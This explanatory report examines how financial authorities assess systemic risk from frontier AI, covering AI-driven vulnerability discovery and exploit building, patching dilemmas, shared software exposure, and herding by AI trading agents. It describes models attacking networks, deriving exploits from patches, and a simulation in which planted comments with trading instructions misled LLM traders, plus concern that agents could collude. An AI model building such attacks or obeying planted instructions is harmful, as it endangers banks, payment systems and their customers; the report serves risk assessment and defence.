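# Systemic risk from frontier AI in banking and insurance: how central banks and financial regulators assess it

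## Systemic risk, the authorities that watch for it, and frontier AI models

Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption spreads until the financial system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as payments, credit and insurance. Central banks and financial regulators have long assessed the systemic risk from bank runs and collapsing asset prices, and more recently from cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Financial authorities then had to judge whether attackers with a model of this kind could disable the financial system as a whole, or would only add to the losses of the firms they hit.

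The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), described thousands of serious flaws that the model had found within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The company was more worried by the model's ability to build such attacks than by its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave the ability to build attacks as one of the main reasons for restricting the model to selected organisations for defensive use.

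Financial authorities are alarmed in large part because banks run on the same operating systems, browsers and servers as everyone else. Banks are also unusually attractive and connected targets. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, points out that payment systems and banks depend on long chains of commercial software, free software and outside suppliers, so a jump in attackers' abilities could affect far more than one institution.

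On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury to warn them. Regulators class all the banks on the list as systemically important. Some sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The meeting is good evidence that officials took the news seriously, but it is only weak evidence of how large the danger was. As Bloomberg noted, none of the flaws that Anthropic had published concerned a financial institution in particular, though one browser attack would have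 let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### What makes a risk systemic

A bank can lose money or fail without threatening the financial system, provided that other firms keep serving the economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines financial stability as the system's capacity to withstand shocks without disruptions severe enough to harm households and businesses (*The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

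The shock may be small, such as a stolen password or a faulty software update. The damage depends on the condition of the firms it hits and on how the system connects them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) distinguishes the two as "microfinancial" and "macrofinancial" vulnerabilities. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a note based on work for the European Systemic Risk Board, name five sources of systemic risk that are mostly macrofinancial.

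In a cyberattack, common exposure means that many firms depend on the same software, supplier or model, so one failure hits all of them. Interconnectedness allows contagion, in which a firm that the attack never touched suffers because a bank that owes it money cannot pay. The standard example of a lack of substitutes is financial market infrastructure, meaning the payment, clearing and settlement systems through which financial firms deal with one another. If a shop's card terminal fails, the customer can pay in cash, but if the system that settles payments between banks fails, the banks may have no other way to settle them.

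The remaining two sources, liquidity mismatch and leverage, are features of balance sheets, and they explain why a computer problem can turn into a financial one. A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. If customers start to doubt the bank, it may not be able to raise cash fast enough to repay them, even if its loans are sound. It may then have to sell assets at a loss, and leverage, which means heavy borrowing relative to a firm's own funds, leaves little room to absorb such losses. The loss of confidence can spread to banks with no technical connection to the original attack, because depositors cannot see which banks are safe and move their money as a precaution.

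If a mid-sized bank botches an upgrade and its app and cards stop working for a day, some customers pay their bills late and the bank compensates them, but the harm stays local. In November 2023, the Chinese bank ICBC was hit by ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's systems until it pays. According to Rodríguez Fernández (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, the attack disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion in Treasury-backed assets. The disruption reached the other parties to those trades as well as the bank's own customers, but it did not become systemic. Looking back in 2025 on recent ransomware attacks at financial firms and their suppliers, the Bank of England concluded that they had not undermined financial stability but had shown how disruption at one firm can cause disruption at others.

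Systematic pressure occurs when the same cause harms many institutions separately. It falls between a local loss and a systemic event, and is easily confused with a systemic event. In July 2024, for example, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike took down banking and payment services at many firms for a time, but the system as a whole kept working.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the European Union's financial system, uses this distinction in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) to explain what the new models might change. According to the paper, stability has depended on some fortunate facts about cyberattacks: they rarely succeeded, they seldom overlapped, and advanced ones took a lot of time and money. If AI makes attacks cheap and easy to coordinate, more disruptions will happen at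 once. The pressure is systematic as long as the financial system can absorb these disruptions, and systemic once they collectively impair its capabilities. On this account, many ordinary attacks might cause a catastrophe even without a brilliant attack on a central institution.

### Who watches for it

Several kinds of authority share the work, and some institutions do more than one job.

Central banks oversee payment systems and often run the most important ones. They also lend to banks that are short of cash in a crisis. Bank and insurance supervisors check whether each individual firm is sound and well run, and they can demand changes. Specialists call this work "microprudential". For instance, the European Central Bank, as supervisor of the largest euro-area banks, told them to assess the new threat without delay and draw up an action plan by 31 October 2026.

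Macroprudential bodies watch the whole financial system because a set of well-run firms can still add up to a fragile system. For example, each bank may have excellent reasons to choose the most reliable cloud company, but if all of them choose the same one, they create a common exposure that no single bank's supervisor would think to object to. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors such risks and can act on them. In the European Union, this task falls to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which does not supervise banks itself. When the ESRB concluded that new frontier AI models were a source of systemic risk, it published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) and asked supervisors to reflect its concerns in their own work.

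International bodies can advise national authorities but not compel them to act. The FSB states in its 2024 report that its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors write standards, which take effect in a country only once its own authorities adopt them. Research by BIS staff has even less formal standing, since it does not necessarily express the views of the BIS or its member central banks.

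These roles overlap. The Bank of England is a central bank, supervises banks and insurers, and houses the macroprudential committee. The Federal Reserve sets monetary policy and has a large network of bank examiners. But AI companies fall almost entirely outside these authorities' oversight. Rodríguez Fernández observes that no banking regulator directly supervises Anthropic, OpenAI or the big cloud companies, although banks increasingly depend on them. Financial authorities rely on the developers and on government testing institutes for much of what they know about the models whose risks they are assessing.

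The EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" can mislead, because it refers to a model's capabilities. A model can belong in it without posing any particular threat to banks.

### The models and the flaws they find

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so the group keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests within weeks, and by October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access. The ESRB defines the term more narrowly in its warning, counting only advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". Its conclusions therefore concern cyber risk, not everything a frontier model might do in finance.

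A model becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. This matters for hacking because an attack proceeds in steps, and each step produces an error message, a log entry or a piece of code that shows whether it worked. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that such quick, unambiguous feedback suits AI unusually well, and that defenders can use it too.

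A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is an update that removes it. By custom, a researcher who discovers a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately and waits, usually for 90 days, before publishing it. The time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in attacks is the defenders' buffer. Until recently, skilled people needed days or weeks to write an exploit, but frontier models can now do it in minutes or hours, according to the ESRB's warning. Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then target firms that haven't installed the update.

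Banks test patches before installing them because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. A bank that receives many critical patches at once has to choose between leaving known vulnerabilities open and patching faster at the risk of causing an outage. The choice affects its operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them in time, when its systems fail.

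Open-weight models partly determine how long a company can keep such a model away from attackers. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Nobody can recall the copies after publication. The ESRB thinks it likely that malicious actors will eventually obtain models comparable to the restricted ones through open release, leaks, theft or their own development. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did little more than allow time to repair software.

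### How authorities saw AI before April 2026

The earlier literature is now history in one respect, since most of it concerned what financial firms did with AI themselves. The FSB's report of November 2024 singled out four vulnerabilities:

- reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models
- markets in which everyone trades on similar models and so moves together
- cyberattacks
- poorly understood models and data inside firms

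The Bank of England's April 2025 paper gave a similar list, with four areas: lending and insurance decisions, trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and the "external cyber threat environment". In the last area, the Bank expected an arms race between firms and attackers and called the overall effect on stability uncertain.

According to Rodríguez Fernández, the orthodox view in 2024 was that AI brought known kinds of operational and cyber risk, which authorities could handle by adapting existing rules. This is slightly unfair to the FSB, whose report already cited research in which language models hacked websites without human help and warned that attackers might gain more than defenders in the near term. Yet the same report cited a survey in which most of the central banks' cybersecurity experts expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks to their field. Its recommendations dealt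 with gaps in data on firms' use of AI, the adequacy of existing rules and the skills of supervisors. According to a summary by the regulatory news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a follow-up in October 2025 was again about monitoring adoption and reliance on a small number of suppliers.

This emphasis continued for at least a few days after the announcement. In a letter that British lawmakers published on 16 April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests the Bank cited in its defence would focus on herding in markets. These older concerns remain, but a bank could limit most of them by being careful about the AI it buys. A bank that runs ordinary software is exposed to Mythos-class attacks even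 if it has never bought any AI.

### What an assessment has to establish

Any assessment of the risk has to consider what the models can do, how exposed the financial system is, and how far harm would spread. Alarming evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a model that can take over a test network may still fail against a bank whose staff are watching for intruders, and a bank with many unpatched software flaws may matter little to anyone but its customers.

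The evidence on capabilities, exposure and the spread of harm also varies widely in quality. Capabilities can be measured in controlled tests, which anyone with access to a model can repeat. To assess exposure, authorities use surveys and supplier registers, but the ESRB concedes that even the EU's mandatory register may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including the free software that commercial products rely on. No frontier model has yet caused a systemic event, so authorities rely on past outages and hypothetical scenarios to judge how far harm would spread. The ESRB published three such scenarios in July 2026 and declined to assign a likelihood to any of them.

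## How an AI-assisted cyberattack could spread through the financial system

The ESRB's paper of July 2026 gives a full account of how AI-assisted attacks could grow into a systemic event. It starts with flaws in software and ends with people moving their money out of banks they no longer trust. The steps are roughly these:

1. AI models find serious flaws faster than human specialists did.
2. Attackers turn known flaws into working attacks sooner, so defenders lose their time buffer.
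3. Banks receive more urgent patches than they can test and install.
4. Critical services fail, either because an attack succeeds or because a hurried patch goes wrong.
5. Many firms fail together, because they run the same software or use the same supplier.
6. The failures hold up payments and settlement, and the public loses confidence.

This sequence can stop at any step. For example, a bank may fall months behind on its patches without ever being attacked, or it may lose its services but restore them the same day.

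### Faster discovery

Critical flaws in commercial software used to turn up fairly rarely, because finding one took a skilled specialist a lot of time. Banks built their routines for handling flaws around this. A bank's security team rates each new flaw by its severity, the likelihood that attackers will use it and the damage it could do to the bank's own systems, then fixes the worst at once and leaves the rest for later.

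Fixing security flaws in order of severity works only while few of them are urgent. Each flaw needs its own assessment, so the ESRB expects a large number of critical flaws to slow the process. Flaws with low ratings would wait even longer, and those ratings may be misleading because frontier models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

There are signs of such a flood. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical flaws, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The database gained about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026.

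They warn against attributing the whole increase to AI, because the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The last figure covers only about seven weeks, up to 18 May. The database omits flaws that attackers keep to themselves, and part of the rise may be good news because defenders are finding and publishing more. Whatever the cause, a bank's security team has about twice as many critical flaws to check against its systems. By September, patching was getting harder to manage every month, according to Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026).

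### The patching dilemma

A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, which endangers firms that have not yet installed it. The ESRB says that even ordinary current models can reliably and quickly identify the flaw from the patch. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals were using language models and AI agents to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

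Suppose a bank needs three days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to use the patch to work out an attack, the bank finishes with 18 days to spare. If they need five hours, the bank is exposed for 67 hours, however diligent its staff. The ESRB calls such a period an "unpatchable time window". Holding back the patch would not help for long, because someone else could still find the flaw.

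A bank could install patches sooner by testing them less. But financial regulation requires firms to test and assess changes to their systems, and the ESRB concedes that these rules may slow down defence. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as an example of what a bad update can do. By one estimate, the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. A rushed patch for a widely used program could do similar damage, and many firms facing the same threat would install it at about the same time.

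Banks face a similar choice once an intruder is inside. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, cites CrowdStrike's estimate that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to others in the network, 65% less than a year earlier. People can do little in that time, so a bank may let software cut off suspicious machines automatically, at the risk that a false alarm stops a service that was working properly.

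In November 2026 a run of outages raised fears of a coordinated cyberattack. On Thursday 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed in many countries, and on Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all US flights for more than four hours. The following Monday JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing payments. On Tuesday Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost some of their systems.

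The government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack linked the outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. At the FAA, work to replace old copper wiring had flooded an older system with data. Clayton linked the NSA's outage to security patches. He said AI had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems had not come back up after the repairs.

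The NSA outage is therefore the only one of the five that an official tied to flaws found with AI, and the agency itself described it as routine maintenance. Some experts interviewed for ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) found the official account plausible. Another, Vasant Dhar of New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything. The outages show how easily maintenance can stop important services, but they are weak evidence that AI has made such disruptions more common.

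### Common exposures

Outages are most dangerous for the system when they coincide, and shared software makes that much more likely.

The flaw in Log4j, a small free program built into millions of devices and business systems, is a well-known case from before the new models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the flaw could give hackers complete control of a machine, and Chinese researchers disclosed it on 24 November 2021. The volunteers who maintained the program took two weeks to release a patch. Attacks had begun by then, and the volunteers had to issue two more patches. Many organisations struggled to install them because Log4j was often hidden inside other software.

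An invented example shows how much a shared component can matter. Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 1% chance in any given week of a failure that stops its services. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same week, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about 0.000008%, or less than one in ten million.

Now suppose that 40 of the banks share a component that has a 1% chance of failing each week, and that they fail only when it does. Each bank is as likely to fail as before, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. The average number of failures is also still one a week. But the chance of ten or more failures in the same week is now about 1%, because all 40 banks fail whenever the component does.

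| Invented case | Average failures per week | Chance of ten or more in one week | How often, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent banks, 1% each | 1 | about 1 in 13 million | every 250,000 years |
| 100 independent banks, 2% each | 2 | about 1 in 29,000 | every 560 years |
| 40 banks share one component, 1% each | 1 | about 1 in 100 | every two years |

The middle row shows the effect of more frequent attacks alone. Doubling each bank's risk makes a week with ten or more failures about 450 times as likely, which supports the ESRB's concern about many ordinary attacks overlapping. The shared component has a much larger effect.

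Banks with the same software set it up differently and patch it at different times, so they would not all fail together. A large supplier may also protect its product better than 40 banks could protect their own. But its protection would have to be much better to offset the risk of so many banks relying on one component. Even if the shared component failed only once in 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, a week with ten or more bank failures would still be over 1,000 times as likely as it would be with 100 independent banks that each had a 1% chance of failing that week.

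Adrian and colleagues focus on the technology that firms have in common. They think the main danger to financial stability is how fast and how widely attacks can spread, much more than new kinds of attack. Criminals were already breaking into networks and stealing data before AI. With AI, they can find a weakness in common software sooner and use it against many more firms before anyone has repaired it.

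If this is right, most existing defences are still useful, but banks need more of them, especially those that limit how far an intruder can get, such as dividing a network into sealed-off parts and giving each account access only to what it needs. The argument may understate how much is new, because an AI agent that carries out an attack without a human operator differs from older tools in more than speed. The paper partly allows for this by saying that defences may need a more fundamental overhaul within a few years.

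Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, is also concerned about technology that many firms share. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026, he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

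### Payments, settlement and confidence

A technical failure turns into a financial one mainly through payments. Banks rely on the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. If a large bank cannot send what it owes, the banks waiting for the money may run short of cash and delay their own payments, even though nobody has made a loss. Deadlines make this worse. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in many markets, demand collateral from members by a fixed time, and a financially sound firm can miss the deadline because its computers are down.

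The outage at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November 2026 was a small example of a problem at one bank affecting others. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that a software bug at the bank delayed transactions for other banks' customers too, including some payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between accounts at different US banks. JPMorgan's spokesman said it was "not a systemic issue", because other banks noticed delays only in their dealings with JPMorgan. The bank had an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports the claim. Bank of America and Citigroup kept their own services running, and Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. A short disruption with a known cause reveals little about one that lasts for a week while an attacker is still inside the network.

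The ESRB is most worried about financial market infrastructures because firms cannot easily replace them. In 2023, the Bank of England had a technical problem with CHAPS, its system for large payments, and in February 2025 the euro area's TARGET payment services had an outage. Adrian and colleagues argue that both disruptions showed that an operational problem can spill over into core markets. The authorities could concentrate on one broken system each time, but an attack on shared software might disable a payment system together with several of the banks that use it.

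Confidence may suffer even if every service returns quickly. The ESRB fears that repeated or simultaneous disruptions would make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money somewhere they think is safer. In its formal warning, it mentions runs on companies or countries that seem less secure than others, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). A bank could lose deposits just because attackers had hit a similar one. Convincing false rumours, which AI makes easy to produce, could speed this up.

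The ESRB bases this last step on reasoning rather than a past case, but it is plausible because a bank whose app has stopped working cannot easily reassure its customers. Adrian and colleagues add that markets may react faster than authorities are used to. They want central banks to include cyber incidents in their plans for crisis lending, and to run exercises that cover cash shortages and forced asset sales as well as computer failures.

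Attacks could also weaken the system more slowly, through the cost of defending against them. The ESRB expects banks to spend more and more on security, which leaves less for their ordinary business and lowers their profits. Small banks would suffer most, because much of the cost, such as specialist staff and licences for defensive tools, does not shrink with the size of the bank. After some years of this, even a bank that had never suffered a serious attack could be less able to survive an ordinary recession.

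### Costs and incentives

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the market may not correct this by itself, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, each with a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack. If an attacker tries every system once and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 63%. A tool that makes attempts cheaper can therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if both adopt it at the same pace.

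Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on a company network uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At mid-2026 prices, each attempt would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and perhaps $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. A successful attack could cost more, because attempts can fail partway. In the tests they cite, even Mythos Preview took over the whole network only some of the time. But a criminal can afford many failed attempts at these prices.

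Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that firms are likely to search too little for flaws in shared software, because a firm that finds and reports one helps every other user but bears the cost alone. For example, if 100 banks use the same free program and a thorough search costing $1 million would save each bank $50,000 in expected losses, the search would save the banks $5 million in total, but no single bank would pay for it. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that authorities and firms should coordinate the scanning of shared code and exchange what they find. Adrian and colleagues also see a case for public intervention, because a firm's interest in security may fall short of society's.

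AI could ease this problem as well as worsen it. If a good model cuts the cost of the search to $20,000, each of the 100 banks would gain by paying for the search alone, though some might still wait for another bank to pay. The bank would need access to such a model, and somebody would still have to write the patch. Meanwhile, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, most "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are cutting their payouts.

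### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. They can use a new model as soon as they get it, while a bank has to keep its services running, follow its testing procedures and wait for suppliers to produce patches. Some of the bank's systems may also be too old to secure.

Wendelborn (2026), in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a special feature in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, also suggests that AI could give attackers an advantage. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), attacks are becoming cheaper and faster while protection costs more. Even well-defended banks are at risk because they may lack access to the most advanced models and because they depend on outside providers.

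AI can also be used to repair software. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, the number of security fixes per month in the Firefox browser rose sixfold, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Defenders may have the advantage in the long run, because a software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its code before customers install it. The ESRB thinks defenders will probably prevail eventually, as they did after earlier changes in technology, but does not say when.

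The Firefox figures show that an organisation with the right tools and staff can repair flaws very quickly, but not how quickly banks can install the repairs in systems that run all day and depend on one another. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the models are using up a limited stock of old flaws, in which case discoveries should slow, or whether each new model will find more.

Experts quoted in the press in November 2026 also thought that repair was lagging. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. His colleague Arun Sundararajan told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not improved as much.

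Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although a greater threat of cyberattacks ought to increase their sales. Many observers thought investors expected AI to make the companies' products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more optimistic possibility, that customers will need fewer of these products because AI has strengthened their own defences.

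Another reply is that most attackers do not need advanced AI, because basic security is so weak. Adrian and colleagues note that in the vast majority of attacks in CrowdStrike's figures, intruders used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. An intruder with a stolen password, for example, can log in without finding a flaw in Linux. Walker reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026) that the ECB's latest annual review of banks found weaknesses in cybersecurity and IT at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores.

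This is a good reason for banks to improve control of accounts and passwords first, which would stop many attacks with or without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI gives attackers no advantage. CrowdStrike's figures cover only detected attacks, mostly from before Mythos Preview. Weak access controls would also help an attacker who has a frontier model, because they let an intruder who gets in through a newly discovered flaw go much further into the network. CrowdStrike also reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, but the company sells protection against them. Aldasoro and colleagues find that data breaches rose markedly in 2025 and that automated ones became more common, but their data cannot establish whether AI contributed, because attackers do not report which tools they used.

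The ESRB's view seems right for the next few years, at least for older systems and for software that banks have to patch themselves. Attackers should have less of an advantage where a supplier can repair a service centrally for all its customers, provided that the supplier acts quickly, which banks have little control over. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported in December on calls for European authorities to act against poor patching by big technology companies.

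## How automated decisions and AI financing could spread market stress

AI could also spread market stress without any attacker. If many firms let similar AI systems manage money, those systems may sell the same assets or pull deposits out of the same bank at the same time, even though each works as intended. A separate danger is that investors could lose the money they have put into AI companies and data centres, even if no AI system malfunctions.

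### Selling and withdrawing together

Suppose that 40 investment funds let AI agents manage some of their bonds, and that nearly all the agents run on the same two or three models. A news service then reports, wrongly, that a large company has hidden some of its debts. The episode might go like this:

1. The agents read the report within seconds, draw the same conclusion and try to sell the company's bonds together.
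2. Dealers, who normally buy bonds and sell them on, see only sellers. They cut the prices they offer or stop buying.
3. The price falls by 5%. Agents that had ignored the report react to the falling price and sell as well.
4. Funds that bought the bonds with borrowed money have to sell too, even if their managers know that the report is false.
5. Those funds also sell other assets to raise cash, so prices fall in markets that have nothing to do with the company.

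The fourth step causes much of the damage. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans. After the 5% fall in price, its bonds are worth $95 million and its own money has shrunk to $15 million. If its lenders limit its holdings to five times its own money, it can keep only $75 million of bonds and must sell the other $20 million, about a fifth of its holdings.

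This can happen without modern AI. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of the market. Language models could cause the same problem in decisions that used to depend on many people reading the news at different speeds and disagreeing about it.

AI agents that manage deposits could quickly leave a bank short of cash. Suppose a hypothetical bank has £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion in cash, and its customers have told AI agents to keep their savings somewhere safe that pays good interest. One morning the bank's app fails. Agents in charge of 30% of the deposits read the same reports of the failure and move £3 billion to other banks within an hour. The bank is now £1 billion short, although its loans are sound. It could borrow from the central bank, but may not be able to arrange that within the hour. Without agents,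 many customers would have heard about the failure in the evening and done nothing.

Deposit insurance should make such a run less likely if the agents take it into account. Some financial firms also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

### Which properties of AI matter

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) matches 13 features of AI with the five sources of systemic risk described earlier, and singles out five features that could amplify risk. The table lists the main links the paper describes.

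| Feature of AI | What could happen | Sources of systemic risk it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Firms react to a shock in the same way | Common exposure, leverage, liquidity mismatch |
| Speed | Selling is under way before anyone can stop it | Common exposure, interconnectedness, leverage, lack of substitutes |
| Excessive trust | Users follow a model blindly, then abandon it when it errs | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch, lack of substitutes |
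| Few suppliers | One supplier's trouble reaches customers who cannot easily switch | Interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, liquidity mismatch |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Authorities discover important links only in a crisis | Interconnectedness, leverage, liquidity mismatch, lack of substitutes |

Another feature on their list, which matters especially in a crisis, is that AI models learn from past data containing few extreme events, so they may estimate extreme losses poorly. If the models' estimates are also alike, bad news about such losses will make everyone revise their estimates at the same time.

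This account explains how AI could worsen a crisis, but authorities cannot use it to estimate by how much. Cecchetti and colleagues think regulators can probably handle the faster pace that AI brings by adjusting existing rules, for instance by requiring banks to prepare for quicker deposit runs. They are less sure that existing rules can deal with the risks of firms using similar models and relying on a handful of suppliers.

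### The Bank of England's analysis of AI agents

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

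The committee's own analysis, published later that month, covered payments, trading and investment. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee found that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent pursued the objectives its owner had set. In payments, the committee was also concerned about who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad transaction, and how a bank can tell whom an agent represents and what the agent is allowed to do.

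The committee considered that firms so far make only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades in the next year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that relayed a Financial Times report.

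Given these figures, AI agents are unlikely to cause a crash soon, but the 2% may understate how much firms already let agents act on their own. In the same survey, 46% had agents that could act within set limits. An agent limited to selling a certain amount per day can still sell that amount at the same time as other firms' agents.

### Experiments on herding

The best-known experimental evidence points against the fear that language models will herd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested language models in classic experiments on investment decisions. In these experiments, each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier participants did and then trades. Participants herd when they disregard their own hint and copy the others.

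The models copied others less often than people did. They followed their private hints 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the finance professionals in the original experiment, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Information cascades, in which participants follow the crowd regardless of their own hints, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the humans'. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models did herd when Hansen and Lee changed the experiment to make herding the best choice, and the models had also inherited some human biases.

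Firms can trade in the same direction at the same time without copying one another, so the study's reassuring findings about copying do not rule this out. Participants in such experiments get different hints, whereas agents at many real firms may read the same news. If those agents run on similar models, they can all sell at the same time even if each relies entirely on its own analysis.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this possibility. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that simply responded to a gap between the asset's price and its true value. If what remained were independent, it would largely cancel out across many traders. If it were correlated, some of it would persist however many traders there were:

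variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance (a measure of scatter) of one model's remaining trades, and ρ is the average correlation between models. As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second does not, which sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. If the models were independent, 100 of them would reduce it to 0.00021.

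More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, banks will not gain much diversity by choosing different suppliers. However, the result is based on 21 pairs formed from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent.

Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had sound information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of the market grew. The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the value shown was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time,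 compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This was a harsh test because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower value and no trader had another source of news. But the simulation also left out two sources of market stress. Its dealer always traded at a fixed margin, while real dealers may withdraw, and it had no lenders who could force a fund to sell. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the bond example better than the later steps, which cause most of the harm.

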